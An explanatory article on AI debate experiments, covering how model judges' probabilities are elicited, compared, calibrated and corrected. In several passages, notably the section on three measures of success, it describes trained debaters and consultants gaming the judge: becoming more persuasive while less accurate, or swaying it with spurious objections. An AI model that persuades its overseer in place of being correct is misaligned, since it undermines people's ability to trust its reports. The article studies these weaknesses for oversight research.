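# Language-model judges that give probabilities in AI debate experiments

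## Debate experiments and the role of the judge's probability

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two models argue against each other and a judge decides which answer is correct, or whether a given answer is correct. The judge may be a person, but in many experiments it is another language model, usually weaker than the debaters. A model judge often gives its decision as a probability that an answer is correct. This probability, the judge's confidence, can serve as the debaters' reward in reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

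Debate is a method in scalable oversight, the study of how to give useful feedback on work that the supervisor could not do or check alone.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate to address a limit on human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks to a machine, and they can judge others that they could not perform themselves, such as a simulated robot's backflip. On harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be wrong in a way the person also misses. That criticism then needs to be criticised in turn, and repeating this step leads to a debate.

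"AI Safety via Debate" describes a zero-sum game in which two models see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements until a judge picks a winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever damages the other's case.

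A debate follows only one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, but it can still give evidence about which answer is better, as a game of Go between strong players does about opening moves. Irving and colleagues made this precise with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, quick computations) can check answers to problems in the class NP, where each correct answer has a short proof. By watching a debate with polynomially many turns and perfect play, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. The judge in the analogy applies its rule without error, which no human or language model does.

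With real judges, the proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues gave reasons to believe this claim and reasons to doubt it. One reason for doubt is that a debate has room for only one line of argument, which may not change the judge's mind if a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes.

Debate was proposed mainly as a way to train models. After training, a model can give its opening answer without a debate, so the final measure of success is whether training has improved those opening answers.

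### The first experiment

According to Quanta Magazine, language models were too weak to hold a debate in 2018, so the three researchers instead ran a toy experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Both players saw the whole image. One defended the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, up to a total of four or six, to the judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else.

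The researchers trained the judge in advance to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels and kept it fixed during the game. Training it alongside the players would have assumed that the truth was known during the game, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge. The player whose digit received the higher logit won. A logit is the raw score that a network computes for each class before converting the scores to probabilities. So even here a graded output of the judge decided the game, though it mattered only which of the two scores was higher.

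The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 48.2% when it saw four. When the pixels came from a debate, the honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. To win on an image, the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies about it. The liar, however, had to name a digit at the start and keep to it, which made the honest player's task easier. When the liar could change its answer during the debate, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

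The comparison with random pixels doesn't show whether the judge gained from having an opponent in the game or from having any player choose the pixels. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest player could not show that a stroke was missing. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, and they found where it was easy to fool.

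### Consultancy and the hidden passage

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced a fairer comparison, called consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single expert argues for an answer without an opponent. The consultant defends the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, and the judge does not know which. They designed this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training models on people's ratings. If raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, their ratings train a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

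A standard setting for debate experiments uses QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice reading questions about passages that average some 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend, a format called assigned-answer debate. The debaters can read the passage, but the judge sees only the question, two candidate answers, the arguments, and short quotations that software has checked against the text. Because the passages used in the debate experiments are science fiction stories, general knowledge hardly helps, and the judge has to rely on the debaters.

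Human judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy when the debaters and consultants were also human. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued before human judges instead, debate had no advantage (78% accuracy, against 80% for consultancy), seemingly in part because GPT-4 debated poorly and kept repeating its quotations.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then used stronger debaters, with both humans and language models as judges. The model judges scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges did better under every protocol. But reinforcement learning needs a very large number of verdicts, and Irving and colleagues had already expected that people would not have time to judge every debate.

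Assigning answers guarantees that one debater defends the truth and fixes the odds at 50/50. It also departs from the original game, in which both players could choose the same answer and nobody had to lie. It gives the debaters more knowledge than the judge, but not necessarily better reasoning, and the judge relies heavily on the checked quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up another version of the story.

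### A proposer and a critic

In the other common setting, a proposer writes its own answer to an open question, a critic argues about whether it is correct, and the judge decides whether to accept it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics problems, with a critic assigned to argue against the solution and a judge from a smaller model class. The research group Arcadia Alignment uses programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. A program can check the answers to such tasks, so the experimenters can measure correctness without using it in the reward.

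This is closer to how people would use a trained model, but the judge loses a safeguard because there may be no one defending the right answer. Whether the critic helps depends on both the critic and the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of debater and judge on code and logic tasks, and debate significantly beat consultancy in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, the judge checked far less after a critic had spoken.

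With newer models, too, whether debate helps a weak judge depends on the judge and the task. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in one condition debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

### Why ask for a probability

A debate judge can either name a winner or give the probability that each answer is correct. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on this line of research, described how a probability can set the rewards. If the judge is 75% confident that answer A is correct, debater A gets a small positive reward and debater B a small negative one. Suppose each debater's reward is the probability of their answer minus one half. Then A gains 0.25 and B loses 0.25. At 99% confidence,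 these amounts would rise to 0.49, and at 51% they would fall to 0.01. If the judge only named a winner, A would get the same reward in all three cases.

A probability also lets the judge remain undecided. Bowman wanted judges to be free to stay at 50–50 even when one debater was clearer and answered every point, if that debater had not shown that their answer must be right. He was willing to let many debates end undecided as long as the confident verdicts were correct. Khan and colleagues found something similar with human judges in one form of debate. When they discarded verdicts below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

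Probabilities also have a more practical use in ranking answers. Someone picking the best of fifty candidates needs a score that separates them, but Arcadia Alignment notes that a judge sampled five times may give many candidates five votes out of five. The group therefore takes a finer score from the judge model's internal probabilities.

### Calibration and discrimination

These experiments depend on the judge's probabilities being meaningful, which they can be in two ways. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its verdicts are right, so about 80% of the verdicts to which it gives 80% are right. It discriminates if it gives higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones.

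If a judge sees pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and gives every answer 50%, it is perfectly calibrated because half the answers are right. But it is useless for training, because every debater receives the same reward whatever it argues. A judge that always gives the right answer 60% and the wrong one 40% is badly calibrated, because the answers it rates at 60% are always right, but its discrimination is perfect. The second judge provides a much better reward, because it always gives the right answer a slightly higher probability.

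AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, 2026). The first judge has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random ranking, and the second has an AUROC of 1.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in published work on models' confidence in their own answers. Using this signal to cut an error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers, despite the good calibration. Calibration still matters when someone acts on the exact probability. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time, so a reward based on that confidence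 would have been too large for the winners.

### Three measures of success

Experimenters report three measures of success that are easy to confuse. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the true answer. Win rate is how often the judge sides with a given debater. It measures persuasiveness, and experimenters can compute it without knowing the true answers. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, regardless of the judge's verdict.

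Debaters in assigned-answer debates do not choose which answer to defend, so these debates have no proposer accuracy. They can still show that a judge has become better informed. But in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael stressed that the aim is to make the trained model more accurate, and that making the supervisor more accurate is not enough.

Some invented figures show how far the measures can come apart. Each row describes 100 questions that a proposer has answered.

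| Situation | Correct answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Win rate | Judge accuracy | Proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 60 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Proposer learns to persuade | 55 | 52 | 28 | 80% | 69% | 55% |
| Proposer improves, critic bullies the judge | 75 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 55% | 75% |
| Proposer's errors become obvious | 50 | 45 | 0 | 45% | 95% | 50% |

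In each of the last three rows, one measure has risen since the start and the other two have fallen. Experiments have produced similar patterns. Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy fell as consultants won more often. On programming problems with no critic, Arcadia Alignment saw a proposer's win rate rise and its accuracy fall. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections.

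An experimenter who plans to train on a judge's probability needs to know whether it is calibrated, whether style affects it (for example, whether a longer or more confident argument gets a higher probability for the same content), and whether optimising against it rewards true answers or convincing ones. A judge that was calibrated when tested may not stay calibrated during training, because optimised debaters produce arguments unlike those in the test.

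## Getting a probability out of a judge model

To get a probability from a judge model, an experimenter can ask it to write a percentage, read the probabilities it computes for the words "yes" and "no", or run it several times and count its verdicts. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods on judges that had to pick the better of two answers.

Some debate experiments don't need a probability. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge only had to label an answer correct or incorrect.

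### Written percentages

The simplest method is to ask the judge for its confidence. Tian and colleagues prompted the judge to select one of two outputs and give a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score refers to whichever output the judge selected, so the experimenter has to convert it before using it as a reward. If the judge selects B with a confidence of 80, A gets a reward of 0.20.

This method takes one call and works with any model, including those whose providers return only text. The judge can also reason before it answers if the prompt allows it. The prompt above asks for the confidence score before the explanation, so a judge without hidden reasoning produces the score before any reasoning.

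The judge writes the percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing guarantees that it is calibrated. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo's written percentages were overconfident. Written percentages also tend to bunch together, so they do little to separate a good argument from a slightly better one. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, 73% of GPT-4.1's written scores were between 5 and 15 points from an end of the scale, which for a judge rating its own choice mostly means between 85 and 95.

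### Answer-token probabilities

Before a language model writes each token, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits to probabilities. If the judge has to answer with one word, these probabilities show how close it came to giving the other verdict. Arcadia Alignment shows its judge a programming problem, a candidate solution and any debate about it. The judge must output only "yes" if the solution will pass all the hidden tests, and only "no" if it won't. The score is

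P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

Suppose the judge model gives "yes" a probability of 0.42 and "no" a probability of 0.28. The score is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. The remaining 0.30 belongs to other tokens, perhaps "The" or a capitalised "Yes", and does not affect the score. Probabilities of 0.042 and 0.028 would also give 0.60, although that judge would hardly ever answer in the required form. It is therefore worth checking the two words' total probability and adding in variants such as "Yes".

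The score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". In the example *d* is about 0.41. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

When two debaters argue for assigned answers, the judge's probability can be read from the tokens of the debaters' names instead of "yes" and "no". Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to write a winner and a percentage, but found that the probabilities of the name tokens were better calibrated than the written percentages.

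An answer-token probability of 0.60 means that if the judge answered the same prompt many times at a temperature of 1, 60% of its "yes" or "no" answers would be "yes". Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0 the model always writes its most likely token. The probability describes only the judge's next word, so a calibration test is needed to show how often such answers are correct.

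The method is cheap because the judge writes a single token. For each question, Arcadia Alignment spent around $500 generating about 52,500 solutions, critiques and rebuttals, and about $3 on judging.

As of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models returned no token probabilities, and OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them when reasoning was on, according to *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026). Arcadia Alignment therefore used only open-weight judges.

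Answer-token probabilities can be useless even when they are available. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against source documents and return its analysis and verdict in JSON, a structured text format common in automated evaluation. On three public datasets, at least 99.4% of the answer-token probabilities were above 0.999. A reward based on these probabilities would be almost the same as one based on the verdict alone. Rescaling them could not help much, because they hardly varied.

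### Vote shares

The third method samples the judge repeatedly. Kenton and colleagues used it to train a proposer, Alice, and a critic, Bob, on mathematics problems. The judge reads the debate, reasons step by step and names Alice if it judges her final answer correct or Bob if it doesn't. It does this eight times for each debate, and Alice's reward is the fraction of votes she gets. If six of the eight votes go to her, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

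With eight votes, the vote share is a rough estimate of the judge's underlying rate of siding with Alice. Its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of votes. For six votes out of eight, this is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15, so the underlying rate could easily be 0.60 or 0.90. Halving the standard error takes four times as many votes.

Eight votes can also produce only nine different scores, from 0/8 to 8/8. This matters most near the ends of the scale. A judge that sides with Alice 90% of the time will give her all eight votes in 43% of cases, and one that sides with her 99% of the time will do so in 92%. The experimenter can't tell these two judges apart from a score of 8/8. If fifty candidate answers each had an underlying rate of 0.90, about 21 of them would score 8/8 and tie for first place.

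Votes from a reasoning judge also take a lot of computation. In the runs without a critic, the judge's responses were at first about 3,000 words long, so eight votes on one solution took about 24,000 words, compared with one word for an answer-token probability.

### Why a reasoning judge needs votes

If the judge answers immediately, repeated voting is a slow way to measure the answer-token probability. At a temperature of 1, the share of "yes" votes approaches that probability as the number of votes grows. At a lower temperature, the share is more extreme. With the 0.7 that Tian and colleagues used, an answer-token probability of 0.60 would become a vote share of about 0.64. Their prompt for repeated sampling put the verdict before the explanation, so the judge answered immediately. For GPT-4.1, the two methods gave nearly the same average gap between confidence and accuracy, 34.9 percentage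 points with votes and 34.5 with token probabilities.

The methods give different results when the judge reasons first, because its reasoning has usually settled the verdict before it gives one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how far judges spread their probability over the possible verdicts. When GPT-4o chose between two answers on one benchmark, the average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 if it answered immediately and 0.002 if it explained itself first.

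Suppose that a judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 after half of its attempts at reasoning and 0.01 after the other half. Its overall chance of saying "yes" is 0.50, but the token probability after any single attempt is either 0.99 or 0.01. An experimenter therefore needs repeated attempts to estimate the overall chance. Averaging the token probabilities over those attempts would give almost the same result as counting votes, because the values are so close to 0 and 1.

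It is less clear how much a judge gains from reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' tests, judges that scored answers on a numerical scale were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. But small models that chose between two answers often needed to reason first. The accuracy of one of them, Prometheus-2-7B, fell from 75% to 33% on one benchmark when it had to answer immediately. The tests used older models, mostly to judge the general quality of chatbot answers, so the results may not apply to a current model checking a proof.

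Arcadia Alignment tested whether its findings depended on the judge answering in one word, without reasoning. On the programming problems, the group let the judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reason before answering, and replaced the token probability with the share of eight samples that gave the answer. The conclusions hardly changed. The only considerable difference was that, with no critic and only the proposer optimised, the selected solutions were correct more often when the judge reasoned. The group's explanation is that a stronger model's critique gives more useful information than the judge's own extra reasoning does.

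This is reassuring about the one-word judge, but the check covered only one judge model and one of the group's three kinds of task. It also used best-of-N, which puts less pressure on the judge than training does. When Kenton and colleagues removed their judge's hidden reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, it held up much worse during training.

For a reasoning judge, a single written analysis may be able to replace repeated sampling and take less compute. Qi and colleagues compute a confidence from features of that analysis, such as the fraction of reasoning steps that agree with the verdict and the fraction of quotations that appear in the source. In a fact-checking test, this confidence ranked right verdicts above wrong ones better than a method that compared five samples (an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.58). But the formula needs labelled examples to set its weights,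 and nobody was optimising arguments against it in these tests.

### A consistent judge can be wrong

A vote share measures how consistently the judge reaches a verdict. If the judge gets a theorem wrong, it may repeat the mistake in all eight samples and give a wrong answer 8/8 votes. The samples are drawn separately, but they all come from the same model reading the same transcript, so they share its systematic errors. Taking more votes brings the share closer to the rate at which the judge picks that answer, which may be far from the probability that the answer is correct.

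Tian and colleagues sampled DeepSeek-V3 ten times on each of 350 difficult pairs of answers and took the majority verdict, which was right only 51% of the time. The average gap between vote share and accuracy was 48 points, so the ten votes must have been nearly unanimous on most pairs.

Answer-token probabilities have the same weakness, and DeepSeek-V3 did no better with them. But people may trust a vote more, because eight votes out of eight looks like agreement among eight judges.

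### Averaging over both speaker orders

Whichever method an experimenter uses, the judge's probability may depend on whose argument comes first in the transcript. Khan and colleagues therefore had the judge read every debate twice, once in the original order and once with the debaters swapped. If the judge gives A's answer 0.80 when A comes first and 0.60 when A comes second, the averaged score is 0.70.

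When averaging the judge's probabilities from the original and swapped orders, the experimenter needs both to refer to the same answer. If the judge gives a probability for whichever answer comes first, it might report 0.80 for A in the original order and 0.40 for B in the swapped order. The experimenter has to convert the 0.40 for B to 0.60 for A before averaging.

The gap between the scores from the two orders is also worth recording, because the average doesn't show it. Scores of 0.56 and 0.54 average to 0.55, and so do 0.95 and 0.15. The first pair comes from a judge that is consistently unsure. In the second, the judge is confident both times but changes its verdict with the order, so the average is weak evidence about the arguments.

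Even so, a debate can be informative when the two orders give different verdicts. If A gets 0.80 in one order and 0.40 in the other, the verdicts cancel out, but the average of 0.60 favours A. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods using Llama-3.1-8B as a judge that could also declare a tie. Its accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the verdicts from each order and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before taking a verdict. All of this gain came from pairs on which the two orders disagreed, since both methods give the same verdict on the others.

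Swapping the order of the arguments doubles the number of calls, although an experimenter who already takes eight votes can avoid this by taking four in each order. Swapping only works if the arguments make sense in either order, as they do when both debaters write at the same time. In a proposer–critic debate, the critique has to come after the solution because it responds to it.

Arnesen and colleagues randomized the order of the debaters, which removes the order bias on average but leaves it in each individual score. When they compared two debater models, they also held each debate twice, with the models swapping answers the second time, and averaged the judge's confidence in each model over the two debates. This corrects for the fact that one answer may be easier to defend. Consultancy has no order to swap, but they averaged there too, over two separate consultancies in which the consultant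 argued for opposite answers. If the judge gives A 0.80 when the consultant argues for A, and gives B 0.70 when the consultant argues for B, then A's two scores are 0.80 and 0.30, which average 0.55. Averaging removes much of the effect of the judge's tendency to favor whichever answer the consultant defends.

### Matching the method to the use

Ties are the biggest problem when scores are used to select the best candidate. Noise is also a problem, because a candidate may score highest by chance. Small differences between scores can be informative. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 9, the most likely rating was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. Averaging the nine possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, picked the better answer in 72% of those ties.

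Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs. Arnesen and colleagues measured the judge's confidence after each of two speeches and used the difference to set how strongly the model should prefer one speech to the other. If the judge had been equally confident after both, the model would have learned no preference between them.

Reinforcement learning tolerates noise better, because the model learns from many debates and the random errors tend to cancel out. Even a single vote is an unbiased estimate of how often the judge sides with a debater. Averaging eight votes reduces the typical error from about 0.43 to 0.15 when the underlying rate is 0.75. This makes it practical to use a judge that reasons. For any of these uses, written percentages are mainly a fallback for when the provider hides token probabilities and repeated sampling costs too much.

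| Use | What matters most in the score | Suitable method | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (best-of-N) | Few ties, little noise, low cost per candidate | Answer-token probability from a judge that answers immediately | Khan and colleagues; Arcadia Alignment |
| Preference training | Meaningful differences between two outputs | Answer-token probability, averaged over both speaker orders if possible | Arnesen and colleagues, with random speaker order |
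| Reinforcement learning | A judge that can reason; some noise is acceptable | Vote share over several reasoning samples | Kenton and colleagues, with eight votes |

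## Measuring and improving the judge's calibration

To check a judge's calibration, an experimenter runs the judge on debates with known answers and compares its probabilities with those answers. The two usual summary figures are the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE). A judge can do well on one and badly on the other because they measure different things.

### The Brier score and expected calibration error

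The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

*N* is the number of debates, *p*ᵢ is the judge's probability that a given answer in debate *i* is correct, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A probability of 0.90 adds 0.01 to the sum when the answer is correct and 0.81 when it is wrong. A judge that gives 0.50 in every debate scores 0.25, and any higher score is worse.

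To compute the ECE, the experimenter sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence. In each bin *m*, the gap is the difference between the share of verdicts that were right, acc(*m*), and the average confidence, conf(*m*). The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts *n*ₘ in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) |acc(*m*) − conf(*m*)|

Here is an invented example with 500 verdicts.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
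|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.060 |
| 75% | 200 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.020 |
| 55% | 100 | 54% | 0.01 | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.082, so the judge's confidence differs from its accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average. Almost three quarters of the error comes from verdicts given with 95% confidence, which would also produce the largest rewards.

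The Brier score of the same 500 verdicts is 0.208, of which only 0.010 comes from miscalibration. The other 0.198 would remain even if the judge lowered its confidence to 80%, 70% and 54%, because right and wrong verdicts in each group would still have the same confidence.

If the judge gave every verdict a confidence equal to its overall accuracy of 70.8%, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score would be 0.207, slightly better than before. The original judge's confidence carried some information, but its overconfidence raised the Brier score by more than that information lowered it.

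The ECE is also sensitive to the choice of bin width, as Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) warn in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, where they use the common width of 0.1. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a bin. If the 200 verdicts at 75% were split evenly between easy debates, where 90% were right, and hard debates, where 50% were right, the table would look the same.

### Human and model judges on the same transcripts

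In the main human experiment by Khan and colleagues, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, each as a probability between 5% and 95%. After debates, these judges were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. The scale may explain some of this, since a judge who was certain could not go above 95%. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human judges were overconfident in the verdicts they were surest of.

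The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment had better Brier scores after debates than after consultancies. Their calibration also varied less from person to person after debates, mainly because it varied so much in consultancies where the consultant defended a wrong answer. The experimenters read the transcripts behind every wrong verdict and found that in 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. A judge who sees no evidence against an answer can't easily tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it, and so doesn't know when to be unsure.

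A second human experiment found a similar difference between the protocols. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people gave their confidence before and after reading the arguments. Debate improved their Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, considerably better than these judges did after a consultancy.

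Khan and colleagues also measured a model judge's calibration on debates directly, by giving GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts their human judges had read and recording its answer-token probabilities. Unlike the human judges, GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident under every protocol. When they kept only its verdicts above a confidence cut-off, debate was more accurate than consultancy at every cut-off. Even its most confident verdicts in consultancy were not very accurate.

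The model was better calibrated on debates in which a human judge had asked the debaters questions. Khan and colleagues think this is because the model could read those questions. If so, it was relying partly on the human judge's doubts.

The experimenters also checked the judge's confidence when they swapped the positions of the two answers. If the swap changed the verdict, the judge did not consistently favor either answer, and its confidence should have been near 50%. Its confidence was lower than usual on average, but in a quarter of cases the judge reversed its verdict and was still over 98% confident. The base version of GPT-4, which had not gone through the later training that turns a model into an assistant, always chose answer A, although the experimenters had expected it to give better probabilities.

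### Training a judge on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues wanted to use the judge's probability as a reward, but GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident percentages and also agreed too readily with a lone consultant. It agreed 72% of the time, even before they had trained the consultant to persuade it. Since the consultant was right only half the time, the judge must have been wrong in at least 22% of cases, and a consultant could exploit this tendency to agree.

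They therefore fine-tuned the judge on 1,611 transcripts, 851 of debates and 760 of consultancies. The transcripts came from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, in which people or GPT-4 models made the arguments. For each transcript, the judge learned to output the winner a human judge had chosen and that person's confidence, from 50% to 100%. They used the same judge for both protocols.

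The labels were human verdicts rather than true answers, and about 10% of them may have been wrong. True answers would have been available for these reading questions, but human verdicts are closer to what an experimenter would have on questions that nobody can check. Khan and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on true answers, which made it more accurate. When they trained it to imitate people's written reasoning instead, its accuracy fell.

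Some of the labels also reflected more information than the judge received. For the consultancies from Khan and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge only the first round of speeches, but the human judge gave a verdict after the third. They accepted that this might harm calibration in return for more accurate labels.

After fine-tuning, the probabilities the judge assigned to the debaters' names no longer bunched near 0 and 1. On transcripts held back from training, the judge was more accurate and better calibrated than before, in both debate and consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues describe its final calibration as near ideal. They took the judge's probability from the name tokens, although they had trained the written percentage to match people's confidence.

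A likely explanation is the penalty used in fine-tuning. For each example it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the name in the label. If people chose A in 70% of the transcripts that the model treats as alike, the average penalty on those transcripts is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.70. Disagreements and mistakes in the human verdicts therefore train the model away from overconfidence.

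If this explanation is right, the judge learns how often people would choose an answer, which can differ from how often the answer is correct. Suppose a certain kind of argument fools 80% of human judges. A model trained on their verdicts would learn to assign the wrong answer a probability of about 0.80. It could still be well calibrated on average across all transcripts.

Arnesen and colleagues also changed the consultancy prompt. They told the judge that the consultant was defending a wrong answer half the time and that it should trust only verified quotations. They also asked the judge to consider whether a consultant with the right answer would have had stronger arguments and, if so, to conclude that this consultant's answer was probably wrong.

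### Overconfidence in newer judges

The measurements by Khan and colleagues and by Arnesen and colleagues both used GPT-4-Turbo. The broader evidence on newer judges comes from tests without a debate.

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error. When the models stated their confidence in writing, their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12 percentage points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. It was 18 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39 for GPT-4o.

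More accurate judges generally had a lower ECE, but this doesn't mean that they were better at adjusting their confidence to their accuracy. If a judge is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding accuracy and ECE therefore gives an estimate of its average confidence. For eight of the 14 models, the sum is between 88% and 91%. DeepSeek-R1 was right 77% of the time and GPT-4o 50%, yet both seem to have had an average confidence of about 89%.

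The results for the weakest models are harder to interpret. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Its score may include failures other than choosing the wrong response, such as unusable answers.

A judge that always reports about 90% confidence looks well calibrated on any test where it is right about 90% of the time. Radharapu and colleagues found this pattern with written confidence. For a judge based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the ECE was 0.145 on JudgeBench but only 0.045 on the easier RewardBench, which they attribute to the judge's higher accuracy there. A low ECE on easy debates is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be well calibrated on hard ones.

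The latest models can still be overconfident. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.29 for GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 legal multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two specialised decision models on the same questions. When a question had no correct option and GPT-6 Luna could abstain, it still picked an option 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. The test did not involve debate, but a judge can face a similar problem if the debaters choose their own answers and both are wrong.

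### Correcting the probabilities

If a judge is overconfident in a regular way, the experimenter can correct its probabilities afterwards without changing the model. In temperature scaling, the corrected probability is

σ(logit(*p*) / *T*),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which converts the result back into a probability. The experimenter chooses the value of *T* that fits a set of labelled examples best. A *T* above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.50.

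With *T* = 2, the confidences of 95%, 75% and 55% in the example above become 81%, 63% and 53%, and the ECE falls from 0.082 to 0.035. The judge's confidence in the verdicts originally at 95% now almost matches its accuracy on them, but its confidence in those originally at 75% is now too low, because they needed a smaller correction.

Platt scaling converts a probability *p* to σ(*a* × logit(*p*) + *b*), where *a* and *b* are adjustable. Changing *b* moves all the probabilities up or down, which could help with a judge that sides with consultants too often, since that judge's scores are consistently too high.

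If *T* or *a* is positive, neither method changes the order of the scores, so the judge's AUROC stays the same. Someone using best-of-N would select the same answer before and after the correction. Recalibration changes the size of the rewards, but it doesn't make the judge better at recognising bad arguments.

Radharapu and colleagues used the judge's hidden states, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it reads and writes, instead of the judge's own confidence. They trained a linear probe, a simple regression on these numbers, to predict whether the judge's verdict was right, minimising the Brier score. The probe uses the hidden state at the judge's last token, so it needs only one response, whereas a vote share needs about ten.

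These are the ECEs for the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. The probe's training data came from the same collection as the first test.

| Test | Written confidence | Vote share | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe was much better calibrated on the difficult tests, including JudgeBench, which was not used to train it. On the easier RewardBench it was underconfident, and the other methods did better. Using a probe also requires access to the judge's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models. All of these tests used pairs of fixed answers, whereas if the probe's output became the reward, the debaters would be training against the probe as well as the judge.

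In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one kind of task works on another. They had 13 judges score answers from eight domains, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. In the main experiment, which used eight small judges, they fitted a correction on one domain and applied it to another, for 448 combinations of judge and domain pair.

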